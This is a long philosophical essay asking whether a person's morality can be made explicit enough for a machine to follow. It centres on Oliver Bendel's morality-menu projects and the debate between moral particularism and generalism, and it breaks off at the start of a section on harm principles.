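# Whether a person's moral standards can be made explicit enough to be encoded as a machine's rules of conduct

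## The morality menu and what it asks of its user

Some people who design robots and chatbots think a person could write down her morality for a machine to act by, or at least pick it out from a list. They build machines that act for one person, and they want such a machine to follow that person's moral standards, meaning what she takes to be right, wrong, required or allowed, whether or not she has ever put it into words. Somebody then has to get those standards from her and put them into a form that software can use. The clearest proposal for doing so is the morality menu, by Oliver Bendel of the School of Business FHNW in Switzerland. It is a settings screen on which a user switches a machine's rules of conduct on or off so that the machine acts by her morality.

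### Machine ethics

The menu belongs to machine ethics, the field that studies and builds machines whose behaviour follows moral rules or values. The field had its own symposium in 2005 and a large collection of papers, *Machine Ethics*, in 2011. Researchers can work on such machines without believing that a robot has a conscience. Bendel (2017), in *LADYBIRD*, treats "machine morality" like "artificial intelligence", as a comparison with the human trait that leaves open how far the similarity goes. He thinks that simple moral machines can decide adequately in situations that are not very complex.

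One of the three ways an engineer can put morals into a machine is to write the rules by hand. GOODBOT, a chatbot that Bendel's school built in 2013, had a rule not to lie unless the truth would hurt the user. Three years later, the developers reversed the rule for LIEBOT, which lied systematically, as Bendel's collected *Abstracts* record.

Another way is to let a program learn patterns from cases, so that nobody writes the rule. *The Enhancing Moral Machine E-MOMA* (Petakovic, 2019) compared this with hand-written rules while looking for a chatbot whose morality could change as people talked to it. A learning model can build its own ethical code from the data it receives, but according to the paper, its behaviour no longer changes with what users do once the developer has trained and released it.

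The third way mixes the two, as many current chatbots do. Miss Tammy, a chatbot for schools that Myriam Rellstab and Bendel described in 2025, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. That model already had limits on its behaviour, some of which came from training on people's ratings of its answers. Rellstab then added written instructions and a collection of netiquettes, the codes of good manners that online communities set for their members. In tests with pupils aged 14 to 16, Miss Tammy did better than the plain model on politeness, appropriateness and clarity.

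Whichever method the engineer uses, the machine's morals come from her, her employer, or the people who supplied the cases, and the user does not choose them. Bendel noticed this when he tried out Be My Eyes, an app that uses a language model to describe images to blind people. Its users gain independence, but they also depend on the morality of a provider who can deny them certain descriptions. The morality menu is meant to let users make that choice themselves.

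### The menu and the machines it was designed for

Bendel had the idea for the morality menu in 2018. *Development of a Morality Menu*, a short announcement from the following months, makes the central promise that the owner transfers her own morality to the machine, which then behaves "in the same way as he or she would behave, in detail". Bendel calls the result proxy morality. According to *The Morality Menu as a Model for Siri?*, a 2026 post looking back on the work, a proxy machine carries out moral rules that humans have defined and has no consciousness or responsibility of its own.

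The idea of moral settings is older than Bendel's menu. In *Here's a terrible idea*, the philosopher Lin (2014) imagined a self-driving car with an "ethics setting". One customer might set the car to value his life above all others, another to value all lives equally and minimise harm, and a third to keep her legal costs down. Each of these settings is a whole policy for life-and-death cases. Bendel's proposal is much easier to build because it uses single rules for small situations.

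He began with two design studies. The first was for LADYBIRD, a robot vacuum cleaner that spares certain small animals on the floor. The robot's design dates from 2014, and his students were to build a prototype in 2017. He added a menu design in 2018, but by early 2019 nobody had implemented it.

The second study was for a voicebot like Google Duplex, which telephones restaurants and shops to make reservations for its owner. Duplex imitated human speech, including the "ums", and critics accused it of lying. The Decoder's *The chatbot dilemma* recounts that Google responded by having it identify itself as software at the start of a call. Bendel's design leaves that kind of decision to the owner, with a slider that sets whether the assistant's voice is humanlike or machine-like.

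The voicebot shows more clearly than the vacuum cleaner that a morality menu can affect people who have no control over its settings. If the owner sees nothing wrong in letting the person who answers the restaurant's phone believe he is talking to a human being, she can set the voicebot to mislead him. European law has since restricted this choice. Article 50 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, whose transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers to design such systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The owner may still choose how the voice sounds, but she can't lawfully switch off the disclosure.

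Three students, Ozan Firat, Levin Padayatty and Yusuf Or, built the first usable morality menu between June 2019 and January 2020 for a chatbot called MOBO. *The Birth of the Morality Menu* describes how it works. The user enters some personal information and then uses sliders to turn each of nine rules of conduct on or off. The settings determine whether MOBO pays compliments, shows prejudice in its answers, or threatens the person it is talking to. It uses the person's name, and it addresses her formally or informally, the choice that German speakers make between *Sie* and *du*.

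If all nine sliders move independently, there are 2⁹, or 512, ways to set them, so MOBO can act out at most 512 moralities. That is very few for a population, though a lot for a student project. The items are also an odd mix, because whether to threaten people is a moral matter on anyone's account, while the choice between *Sie* and *du* is mostly one of manners, yet both appear on the same screen in the same format. The user can also switch the threats on. A menu that transfers whatever morality the user has will transfer a bad one too, unless the designer leaves out the bad options, in which case some of the machine's morality is again the designer's.

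In 2022 Marc Heimann, another student of Bendel's, applied the idea to Lio, a care robot made by the Swiss company F&P Robotics. *Co-Robots as Care Robots* (Bendel, Gasser and Siebenmann, 2020) had earlier presented Lio as a co-robot, a machine built to work right beside people, and reported that various nursing and retirement homes had already tried it. But patients had no way to adapt Lio morally. Heimann's prototype, CARE-MOMO, is a morality module with a menu. *A CARE-MOMO for Lio* explains that the principle is the same as for MOBO. The sliders fall into three categories.

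How a person wants to be treated is different from what she thinks is right, and the project descriptions pass over this distinction. According to *The CARE-MOMO Project*, the person in care uses the sliders to determine how she wants to be treated, and in this way transfers her moral and social beliefs to the robot. But a patient may enjoy flattery from a robot and still think flattery a vice. She may want the robot to hide bad news from her, though she would never hide it from her sister. "Proxy" is the right word for the voicebot, because it acts towards other people in the owner's place. Lio acts towards the owner herself, so its settings may record only her wishes and not her moral standards.

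### A file format for morality

Each slider works only on its own machine, so somebody who owned a vacuum cleaner, a voicebot and a care robot would have to fill in three menus. A common format might spare her that. *A Morality Markup Language* reports that Bendel therefore also proposed a Morality Markup Language (MOML) in his 2019 article on the menu. A markup language, such as HTML for web pages or SSML for artificial voices, is a set of labelled tags that specify how a program should treat the text between them.

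Alessandro Spadola, a student at the school, first examined whether existing languages of this kind could already express an owner's sense of right and wrong, and presented his results in January 2020, according to *HTML, SSML, AIML*. Giller (2020) then developed a first version of the new language in *Fundamentals of a new Markup Language*. He argues that morality is not universal, so nobody can impose one set of moral rules on all machines, and individuals must therefore be able to transfer their own preferences to the machines they control. The last step is weak, because moral disagreement may be a reason to let each owner decide about her own floor but is no reason to let her decide how a machine treats strangers.

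The technical aim was a form that both humans and machines can read. Giller used XML, a general format that lets users define their own tags, and developed a schema for it. A schema is a file that specifies which tags may occur and in what order, so that a program can check any document against it. He tested the schema in one scenario.

The check confirms only that a MOML document has a rule where one belongs, not what the words in the rule mean. Two robots from different makers could therefore both accept a file with the instruction to spare insects and then behave quite differently on the same carpet. Giller left the harder task of defining the terms, through a controlled vocabulary or an ontology, for future work.

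### What the projects tested

The morality menu has had little testing. The demonstrations so far show that sliders can change what a machine does, which few people would have doubted. Of the two 2018 designs, the voicebot's menu remained a concept, while MOBO ran and is shown in a video. The CARE-MOMO prototype showed that the functions work on the robot and gave F&P Robotics a basis for its decisions. The company could adopt all or part of the module and improve it after testing it in care homes, but those tests had not yet been done.

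The larger promise was that the machine would behave in detail as its owner would. A test of this would have people set the menu, put them and the machine separately through the same situations, and count how often the two agree. The published project summaries report no such comparison for any version of the menu.

Bendel claims less for the menu than its promise suggests. *The morality menu project* (Bendel, 2020) discusses advantages and disadvantages and concludes that a menu "could be a valuable extension for certain moral machines". His main argument for individual settings already appears in the LADYBIRD paper. Critics of machine ethics had often objected that moral machines must fail because they would need a global ethics on which everyone agrees. Bendel replies that in many situations in the home and garden, only the residents' morality counts. The robot does what its owner would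 do, and she bought it for that purpose, much as other customers buy fair-trade coffee. I find this argument convincing when only beetles are affected, but it gets weaker as more people are involved, as they would be in a nursing home.

Bendel had met this difficulty in 2018, when he discussed a draft patient declaration, a document in which people state whether and how they want a robot to care for them. He thought such a declaration vital, but recognized that individual specifications may conflict with the interests of the hospital or nursing home. Lin pointed out that if customers choose the ethics setting, the manufacturer may escape responsibility and leave users solely responsible for the consequences. Bendel sees no great problem with this for a vacuum cleaner. With a care robot, however, a frail patient would be responsible for the consequences of settings she chose on a touchscreen.

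The menu is supposed to transfer a person's morality to the machine and also make it behave as she would. These are the same only for someone who always lives up to her standards. Bendel told an interviewer in Teachtoday's *The moral of the machine* that "I often do immoral things", and he meant immoral in his own view as well as in that of others. Suppose an owner thinks it wrong to kill spiders but kills them anyway when they startle her. She has to decide whether her robot vacuum should stop for a spider, as her morality requires, or suck it up, as her behaviour would suggest.

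### One slider, worked through

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's screen has a single slider labelled "spare insects". The owner likes ladybirds and would never knowingly kill one, so she turns the setting on.

The word "insects" is already a problem. Spiders and woodlice are not insects, so a robot that follows the label literally will suck them up, but it will stop for clothes moths, cockroaches and flies. Bendel sorts the animals differently in the LADYBIRD paper. He wants to spare ladybirds, other slow beetles and caterpillars, partly because people like them and partly because some of them eat pests. He accepts that people fight moths and cockroaches, and he allows action even against useful insects when they arrive in plague numbers. Because some people vacuum precisely to get rid of spiders, woodlice or flies, he would let LADYBIRD suck up these animals as an exception, but he concedes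 that this contradicts the animal-friendly approach.

So the owner has to draw the line herself, and where she draws it depends on why she spares ladybirds. She may think they are harmless, useful in the garden, capable of suffering, or just pretty. She has never had to choose between these reasons, because each is enough to spare a ladybird, but they lead to different decisions about a wasp. A wasp stings, but it also eats flies and caterpillars, and if suffering is what matters, it presumably has as good a claim to be spared as a ladybird. The danger also varies, since a half-dead wasp crawling across the floor in October is hardly a threat to anyone except the toddler.

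Bendel's method for LADYBIRD would have made the reason explicit. He designed the robot with an annotated decision tree, a diagram of successive yes-or-no checks in which the developer writes a justification beside each branch. The robot checks whether something lies in its path, then whether it is an animal, and then how big it is, since a ladybird is small enough to be sucked into the machine and a cat isn't. The notes give moral reasons as well as reasons of cost and operational safety. A slider keeps the branch without the note, so it records that the owner wants insects spared but not the reason, which would have settled what to do about the wasp.

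The simplest way for the robot to spare an animal is to stop, but if it stops for every ant, it will leave the kitchen dirty. Bendel also considers having it scare the animals away, alert the owner, or collect the insects in a separate container for her to release outside. The container lets the robot keep cleaning but may injure the insects. Each option balances cleaning against protecting the animal differently, and setting the rule to "on" doesn't specify which option the owner wants.

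The robot also cannot identify objects with certainty. LADYBIRD's design combines colour sensors, a check for the pattern of dots and image recognition, because a piece of pizza can also be red with dots. The robot must therefore stop once the probability of a ladybird reaches some threshold, and the right threshold depends on the owner's values. If she would accept twenty needless stops to save one beetle, the robot should stop whenever the chance of a beetle is better than about one in twenty. Few owners have such a number ready, but the robot must use one, and the manufacturer will set it if the owner doesn't.

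More sliders would help somewhat. With one for each of ten kinds of animal, the owner could spare beetles but not moths, and she would have 1,024 possible settings. She still could not make an exception for a plague of ladybirds or for the week when her allergic nephew visits. Each such condition needs another slider, and at some point setting them all would take longer than vacuuming the floor herself.

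### The steps the menu takes for granted

The owner got into difficulties at several different points, and a better screen would remove only some of them. For a menu to do what Bendel promises, all of the following have to hold:

1. She has standards that can be stated. There must be a finite set of rules that gives the right verdict in new cases too, or in the philosophers' term, her morality must be codifiable.
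2. She knows what they are. Sparing ladybirds for years does not show her which principle she has been following, if she has been following one.
3. She has settled which of them to hand over. She may want the robot to be stricter than she is, or may want to keep some decisions for herself.
4. She can word them, or recognise them in a designer's wording. Putting into words a standard that one has so far only applied or felt is called articulation here, and people who write plain-language rule files for AI agents have to do it without even a list to choose from.
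5. She can rank them, and say roughly how much of one she would give up for another when the clean floor and the beetle can't both be had.
6. She keeps them. The robot will go on acting by the settings she chose on the day she unpacked it, and she may answer the same question differently in the spring.

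## Whether moral standards can be written as rules

A morality menu can capture its owner's morality only if that morality is codifiable, meaning that it can be written as rules, and many philosophers think that no adult's morality is. They were mostly debating what makes acts right or wrong, not how to program robots. The menu needs to encode only its owner's standards, which may be mistaken, so only some of these philosophers' arguments apply to it.

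### Aristotle and McDowell on judgement

Aristotle raised the problem in his discussion of equity in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, so sooner or later a case arises that the lawgiver did not foresee, and applying the law as written would be a mistake. A fair judge then decides as the lawgiver would have decided if he had been there. Aristotle compared such judging to the soft lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone. He thought much the same about ethics in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), he held that moral generalisations are true only for the most part and that "judgment depends on perception". A robot's owner is in the lawgiver's position, because she chooses its settings in advance and is not there when something unforeseen happens.

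The philosopher John McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, built on these remarks. His example is a kind person, who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason. This takes more than noticing other people's feelings. Sometimes a decision will upset one person but another has a right to it, and the right is what matters. Someone who can't tell when that is so is soft-hearted rather than kind. Kindness therefore requires a sense of fairness as well. Since any virtue may be relevant in the same situation as any other, McDowell concludes that there is one complicated sensitivity, which people describe with several words. If he is right, separate sliders for kindness, fairness and honesty would divide that sensitivity in the wrong places.

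McDowell also explains what happens when several concerns bear on one decision. Suppose a woman is about to leave for a party when she learns that a friend is in trouble and needs comforting. She stays with the friend. Her concern for her friends only partly explains this, because on another evening she might still have gone out. On McDowell's account, she stays because her friend's trouble stands out to her as the fact that matters, and the party then stops being a reason to leave at all. Someone could predict her choices from a fixed ranking of her concerns, but McDowell denies that anyone could draw up such a ranking in advance for every situation. However carefully she wrote her standards down as rules, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong. This would happen because her view was "not susceptible of capture in any universal formula", even if she had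 not changed her mind.

McDowell thinks it obvious to anyone without a certain prejudice that moral standards can't be written as rules, so he spends most of his effort arguing against the prejudice rather than showing where a particular code fails. The prejudice is that a person who judges consistently must be following some principle, even if she can't state it. Drawing on Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following, he argues that even continuing a series of numbers depends on a shared human sense of what counts as carrying on in the same way. If so, a person can judge consistently without a formula to guide her. But a formula she doesn't use might still fit her judgements.

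### Holism about reasons

Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles, because a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another. His *Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with an example about belief rather than morality. If something looks red to a man, that is normally a reason for him to believe that it is red. But suppose he knows he has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. Its looking red is now a reason to believe that it is blue, and no longer any reason to believe that it is red, even one outweighed by stronger reasons.

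Reasons for action vary in the same way. A law against something is usually a reason not to do it, but it may be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that meddles in private life. Dancy calls this variability the holism of reasons. He argues that moral reasons presumably work like all the others, since nobody can say with any confidence which reasons are the moral ones, and it would be strange if they had a logic of their own. If moral reasons do vary, morality can't depend on principles that give each feature the same force in every case.

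Pleasure is a good test of whether moral standards can be written as rules. When a nurse wipes a feverish man's forehead, the pleasure it gives him counts in favour of doing it. If the man is instead a torturer, sweating from the effort of torturing his victim, Dancy grants that wiping his brow may be considerate, but he thinks the man's sweat gives nobody a reason to do it.

Suppose the pleasure a torturer gets from having his brow wiped is worth 2 points, and helping him torture is worth −100. If the torture merely outweighs the pleasure, wiping his brow scores −98. If his being a torturer cancels the value of his pleasure, it scores −100. If his pleasure makes things worse, as Dancy believes the crowd's enjoyment makes a hanging worse, it scores −102. The act is wrong on all three totals, so the verdict doesn't reveal which total is right. But a machine that stores "pleasure: +2" can only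 produce the first, and in a closer case it would do the wrong thing.

Other facts can affect a reason less drastically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate gives the example of a funny remark. The remark's humour is a reason to make it if the audience will appreciate it, and a stronger reason if the mood is too sombre. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may be no reason at all. Particularists use the term "enabler" for a fact that lets another fact count as a reason, and "defeater" for a fact that stops it from counting.

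Brad Hooker (1999) is a generalist, meaning he thinks morality rests on principles. In *Moral Particularism*, he sees two ways to deal with a sadist's pleasure, which seems to be an exception to the principle that pleasure always counts for an act. One, which he takes from Noah Lemos, is to insist that even this pleasure is good, and that people are appalled because a wicked man gets something good he doesn't deserve. Hooker finds this intriguing but perhaps not compelling, because a pleasure can benefit the sadist without having moral value. The other is to amend the principle so that non-sadistic pleasure always counts for an act and sadistic pleasure always counts against it, which leaves no exceptions.

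A particularist will look for the next exception. Imagine a forger who enjoys hearing a museum director praise his fake Vermeer. His enjoyment isn't sadistic, but it hardly seems a reason to go on praising him, so Hooker may need another clause, about fraud. Dancy describes the same process with promises. A promise gives one a reason to do what one promised, unless the act is immoral, unless one promised under duress, and so on with no obvious place to stop. He allows that critics may eventually fail to think of further exceptions, leaving a very long condition. But he says that this condition is not itself a reason and only guarantees that it contains one. People keep a promise because they made it, and the absence of threats is not part of their reason.

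Dancy may well be right about what a reason is, but the guarantee would be enough for an engineer. It doesn't matter to her which conditions philosophers call the reason. She needs all the conditions under which the robot should keep a promise, but the list of them may be endless.

Holism alone does not show that a rule's list of qualifications never ends. Pekka Väyrynen, and Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, have pointed out that reasons could vary in ways that a rule can describe. According to the survey, Kant arguably thought this about happiness. Making someone happy counts in favour of an act when the happiness, and the way of getting it, are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise it counts for nothing. Dancy replies that if holism is true, such principles would be "cosmic accidents". His opponents answer that this depends on what goodness is. Even if the principles were accidents,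 a robot could follow them as long as they continued to hold.

Dancy allows that a few reasons might never vary, and denies only that morality depends on having enough of them. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity uses "weak particularism about reasons" for the view that some features vary in this way while others always count on the same side. He adds that its defenders can't appeal to a holism about all reasons. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, suggests that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. If so, an owner who spares ladybirds because she thinks they suffer has at least one standard that can be written as a rule, though the rule would not specify how her robot should weigh that suffering against a clean floor.

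### Whether there must be a pattern

People change their moral verdicts as they learn more facts. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, give the example of someone who breaks a promise. At first we think she did wrong. When we learn that she had to break it to save a life, we decide she did right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we go back to our first opinion.

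The three philosophers use this dependence on facts to argue against particularism. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply it to new acts. If right acts had nothing in common that could be described in non-moral terms, this ability would be a miracle. So people must be responding to a pattern in the acts, whether or not they can say what it is. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), which defends a limited particularism against them, traces the argument to the platitude that a word applies to things because of how those things are.

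McDowell had answered a similar argument two decades earlier. A teacher tells or shows a pupil what to do in a few cases, with some explanation of why, and the pupil then handles new cases without further help. McDowell agrees that this is remarkable. But supposing that the pupil has extracted a formula from the examples makes it no less remarkable, because she must then have guessed something her teacher could not put into words. He thinks it more sensible to say that human beings share a nature and a way of life, and that a little instruction is enough to change which situations they find alike.

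This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the pupil has a formula in her head. It is a weaker answer to Jackson and his colleagues, who need only some regularity in what she responds to. If people brought up in similar ways find the same things alike, that is a regularity, and a scientist with enough time could describe it, perhaps in terms of brains and upbringing. Similarly, as the survey notes, a speaker may just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar has rules. Linguists have been trying to write down the rules of English for generations, which suggests that such a description can be very long.

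Dancy also compares moral judgement to language. Competent speakers of English understand "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", but he doubts that any core meaning of "and" covers all three. In his view, speakers know a range of contributions that the word can make. An experienced moral judge likewise knows a range of ways in which something such as cruelty can matter, and can recognise a new one. That seems a fair description of experience, but a range that millions of people learn and share is still a pattern, even if it is irregular.

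Many philosophers have noticed that evaluative words such as "cruel" seem impossible to capture fully in neutral terms. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* argues that the causes of this are general, not specific to evaluation. If he is right, "cruel" may be no harder to capture than many ordinary words, which is slightly encouraging for anyone trying to encode moral standards as rules.

### Principles with exceptions built in

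Few people who say that lying is wrong mean that one must tell a murderer where his victim is hiding. Several philosophers have tried to explain what such principles mean if they allow exceptions. Richard Holton reads them as containing an unstated clause, "that's it". On his reading, an act is wrong if it is a lie and that's it, meaning that no other principle supersedes this one, given the facts. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say instead that lying is wrong in normal or privileged conditions. Their version covers more exceptions, because conditions can be abnormal without any rival principle, as in a game where deception is part of the fun. Väyrynen thinks that suitably hedged principles are enough to explain how people acquire moral knowledge.

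These proposals may successfully defend moral principles against the particularists, but they don't help with writing the menu. As a slider, Holton's principle would be something like "Do not lie, unless another principle matters more here". The owner could agree with it and still have told the robot nothing about when to lie. The rule was meant to replace her judgement, but she must still judge whether an exception applies. Holton himself holds that there is a principle behind each moral truth but that no finite set of principles explains all of them, so one can believe in moral principles and still deny that morality is codifiable.

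Hooker's own defence of principles leaves the same gap. He discusses familiar principles against physical harm, theft, lying and breaking promises, and in favour of justice, gratitude and helping others. W. D. Ross called such duties prima facie, because each holds unless a weightier one overrides it in a particular case. A programmer would like them ranked in strict order, so that a lower duty could be broken only when necessary to avoid breaking a higher one. This would settle every conflict between different duties. Philosophers who follow Ross reject any such order and leave some conflicts to judgement.

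The robot can't act without a function that takes all the reasons in a situation, and whether each counts for or against an act, and returns a verdict on the act. Selim Berker has described this function, and particularists think that nobody could write it out in finite form. Berker objects that they then can't explain what it means for something to count in favour of an act, since they have given up any definite account of how the reasons combine. His objection may be a problem for particularists, but it does not supply the function.

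McKeever and Ridge come closest to claiming that a finite set of moral principles exists. They start from a person of practical wisdom, who judges reliably across the full range of new situations. She could hardly do this if unlimited things might count as reasons or cancel them. So they infer that there are finitely many reasons, enablers and defeaters, that these work in regular ways, and that she grasps them at least implicitly. Mark Schroeder objects that they credit her with too much wisdom. Uri Leibowitz thinks that moral skill can cover a wide range of situations and still fail in utterly novel ones. These objections have more force for a machine's actual owner than for an ideally wise person, because nobody supposes that an ordinary owner judges well in every possible situation.

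Hooker also has a practical reason for wanting rules, whether or not they fit every case. People can cooperate only if they can predict one another, and a person who follows rules is easier to predict than one who judges each case on its merits. Dancy replies that people who judge case by case can be predictable too. That is probably true among friends, but it is less convincing for a care robot that a night nurse has never worked with.

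According to the survey, much of the research comparing rules with expert judgement in other fields finds that rules lead to better decisions. This supports using rules when one wants the best decision, as a doctor does. But the menu is meant to make the machine decide as its owner would, so a rule that judged better than she does would represent her less accurately, even though it would be a better guide.

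### The standards of one person

Whether morality can be codified is a separate question from whether one person's standards can be, and either may be possible without the other. Dancy thinks a cruel response is occasionally what the situation calls for. If he is right, the principle that cruelty always counts against an act is false, but an owner who believes it and never makes an exception has a standard that is very easy to write down. Conversely, even if the utilitarians are right and all of morality follows from one principle about happiness, an owner's standards would not fit on a settings screen if her verdicts depend on who is asking, what they said last week and whether they have apologised.

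Dancy's argument is about which reasons there are, so it is an objection to the menu only if the owner judges as he thinks she should. McDowell's argument is harder to answer. He says the code would go wrong by her own standards, because her outlook can't be stated as a formula.

Even so, there could be a description of how she judges that is too long for anyone to state. Philosophers on both sides mostly accept that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If the same is true of her verdicts, she never judges two cases differently unless there is some non-moral difference between them. (This is an idealisation, since she may be tired.) A complete table could then, in principle, list every situation with her verdict beside it. According to the survey, neither side would call such a table a set of moral principles, because it would include masses of irrelevant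 detail, consist largely of alternatives joined by "or", and explain nothing. A machine could still follow the table despite these faults.

The size of the table does matter. If a robot can detect nine yes-or-no features of a situation, the table has 2⁹, or 512, rows, which a determined owner could fill in over a weekend. Each row can contain a yes or a no, so there are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, ways to fill in the table, compared with 512 settings for MOBO's nine sliders. The table has so many more possibilities because it lets the force of each feature depend on all the others, as holism allows. With thirty features, the table has more than a billion rows, too many for anyone to fill in by hand.

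Real people use very little of this freedom. Nobody's verdicts look random from row to row, and any pattern in them allows a shorter description. One person's standards can therefore be more or less codifiable. Someone with a few firm rules and a handful of exceptions is nearly codifiable, while the woman who skipped the party may need a description that fills volumes and uses terms she would not recognise.

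### Encoding a standard without stating it

Nobody has to write those volumes by hand. An engineer can show a neural network many examples, adjust the numbers inside it until its answers match, and then use it on new cases. *Do androids dream of being good people?* (2023), an article on what machine ethics can teach people about human ethics, describes a program that learns tic-tac-toe in a similar way. The program explores every way a game can go, marks each combination of moves by its result, and ends up with the best possible strategy, which no programmer wrote down. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) say that deep learning is powerful at imitating the skills in its training data but that its inner workings are opaque. (This is John Hooker, a different philosopher of rules.) Language models now handle "and" in all of Dancy's examples without having been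 given a rule for it.

Encoding a standard is different from making it explicit. An engineer encodes a standard by putting it into a form that makes a machine act on it, whereas making it explicit means stating it so that people can read it and argue about it. The two are easy to confuse because a slider would do both at once. But a network trained on an owner's verdicts might encode her standards even though neither she nor the engineer could say what they were.

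McDowell leaves room for this, since he accepts that a person's physiology might give a scientist good grounds for predicting how she will go on. He rejects only the idea that some inner formula is guiding her. He also imagines a man who continues a series of numbers correctly but feels cut off from what he is doing, as if habit had taken over from his reason. The network would at best resemble this man, but that would be good enough for sparing beetles.

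A slider, though, lets the owner, a nurse or a court see what she chose, whereas with a network she can only watch what it does. Even if it has matched her judgment in a thousand cases, it may differ in the next. People run the same risk with each other, but McDowell thinks they can be confident because they share a human sense of what is similar to what. A machine has that sense only as far as its training has provided it, and the owner would have to test for it.

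### The dispute in machine ethics

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used the case against codifiability to argue against autonomous weapons. Their anti-codifiability thesis is that moral theory can't take the form of universal rules that somebody without moral judgement could apply correctly in any situation. A machine that only follows rules would therefore make moral mistakes, and a weapon's mistakes kill people. The argument is strong against hand-written rules but much weaker against a trained network, because the calculations inside a network are not rules about lying or killing, and learning from cases is roughly what McDowell's pupil did. The three philosophers also argue that even a machine that always chose correctly would not act for the right reasons.

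The 2023 article on androids rejects both hand-written and learned ethics. It argues that engineers like Kantian ethics because it resembles a program and utilitarianism because it resembles a cost-benefit calculation, while virtue ethics is hard to turn into rules. It criticises learned ethics for reducing morality to imitating the majority. That objection is serious if one wants a good machine, but Bendel's proxy is designed to imitate, and it imitates one person rather than the majority.

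Other researchers have formalised moral principles. Selmer Bringsjord and his collaborators used deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission, to represent principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes the harm a person intends from the harm she merely foresees. Kim and colleagues work with principles of universalisation, autonomy and utility. They treat each of a machine's rules as an action plan of the form "If the facts are such-and-such, then do A". They derive test propositions for each plan from the principles, and the plan is ethical only if these propositions are true. Machine learning may help determine whether the propositions are true, but it is not used to set the principles.

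One of their arguments for rules has aged badly. A person who can think that it is wrong for Jane to lie to Mary can also think that it is wrong for Mary to lie to Jane, and they doubted that a network working purely by association could make the switch. Language models now do so without difficulty. The rule they offer for the example is more interesting. It is wrong, they suggest, for any agent to lie *gratuitously* to someone. In logical notation:

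∀x ∀y (x gratuitously lies to y → x acts wrongly)

The logic is valid, and a computer can apply it to Jane, Mary or anyone else. But the word "gratuitously" has to exclude lies to the murderer at the door, lies in the card game and every other exception that particularists have thought of. Somebody still has to tell the machine which lies are gratuitous, because that is not a plain fact it could look up.

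Kim and colleagues also warn against deriving what a machine ought to do from what people do. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users, some of whom sent it racist and misogynistic remarks, and it began making similar remarks. The warning also applies to the proxy, because a perfect description of an owner's standards would show how she judges but would not be a reason for anyone to let her robot treat other people by those standards.

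The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn gives a more modest answer to the anti-codifiability thesis. She argues that a machine does not need the whole of morality, and that partial codification may be enough for one job in one kind of place. Even Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, who argue that exceptionless general principles can't capture all of morality, accept that principles can systematise part of it. Misselhorn has proposed a module for robots that care for old people at home. Designers would fix a framework of values in advance, and the module would learn how each user weighs, for instance, privacy against risks to her health. The user would not have to state a complete code.

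A narrow job makes the table shorter. The vacuum cleaner can only stop, go round or carry on, so it needs no rules about promises. A particularist would reply that limiting what a machine can do does not limit what may matter to the decision. Suppose there is a beetle on the kitchen floor, and a baby is crawling towards some broken glass. The owner would want the robot to go on cleaning despite the beetle, though she wasn't thinking of babies when she set the slider for insects. The designer can add a rule about glass. She can also have the robot stop and call the owner whenever it detects something outside the cases it was built for, but that only works if it detects the glass.

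## Whether people can state the principles they judge by

Even if a person's moral standards could be written as rules, she might not know the rules. McDowell's pupil judges new cases well without a formula, but a robot's owner has to tell the robot what standards to follow. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how much people know about the reasons for their own judgements. They usually change one factor, see whether people's judgements change with it, and then ask them why they judged as they did.

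### Mistaken reports of one's own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by were asked to pick the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

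Nisbett and Wilson also discuss experiments on a moral choice, whether to help a stranger. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that the more people who overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure in another room, the less likely each of them is to help. Latané and Darley asked their subjects in every way they could think of whether the presence of others had influenced them, and the subjects kept saying that it had not.

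Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people can't observe the mental process that leads to a choice, so when asked about it, they consult a general theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice. In one experiment that supports this, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students got a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said that it had increased the effect on them. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same thing, so those who had read it knew no more about what had moved them than students who were guessing.

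On this account, people's reports are often correct, because the real cause is often noticeable and the kind of thing they would expect. Someone who says she spares ladybirds because they are harmless may well be right, even though she didn't find that reason by looking into her own mind.

The experiments don't show how often people are wrong in general. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected mistakes, and they grant that some subjects may have been right to think other causes more important. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon later defended verbal reports as a rich source of data when combined with other data. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* treats their disagreement with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of how polarised views of introspection had become.

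A judgment can also have a cause that the person wouldn't accept as a standard. Nobody thinks that stockings are better for being on the right, and an owner would not want her robot to copy a habit like that. To fill in a morality menu, she needs to know which features of an act she thinks make it right or wrong. Psychologists in Marc Hauser's group at Harvard tested more directly whether people know this.

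### Three principles about harm

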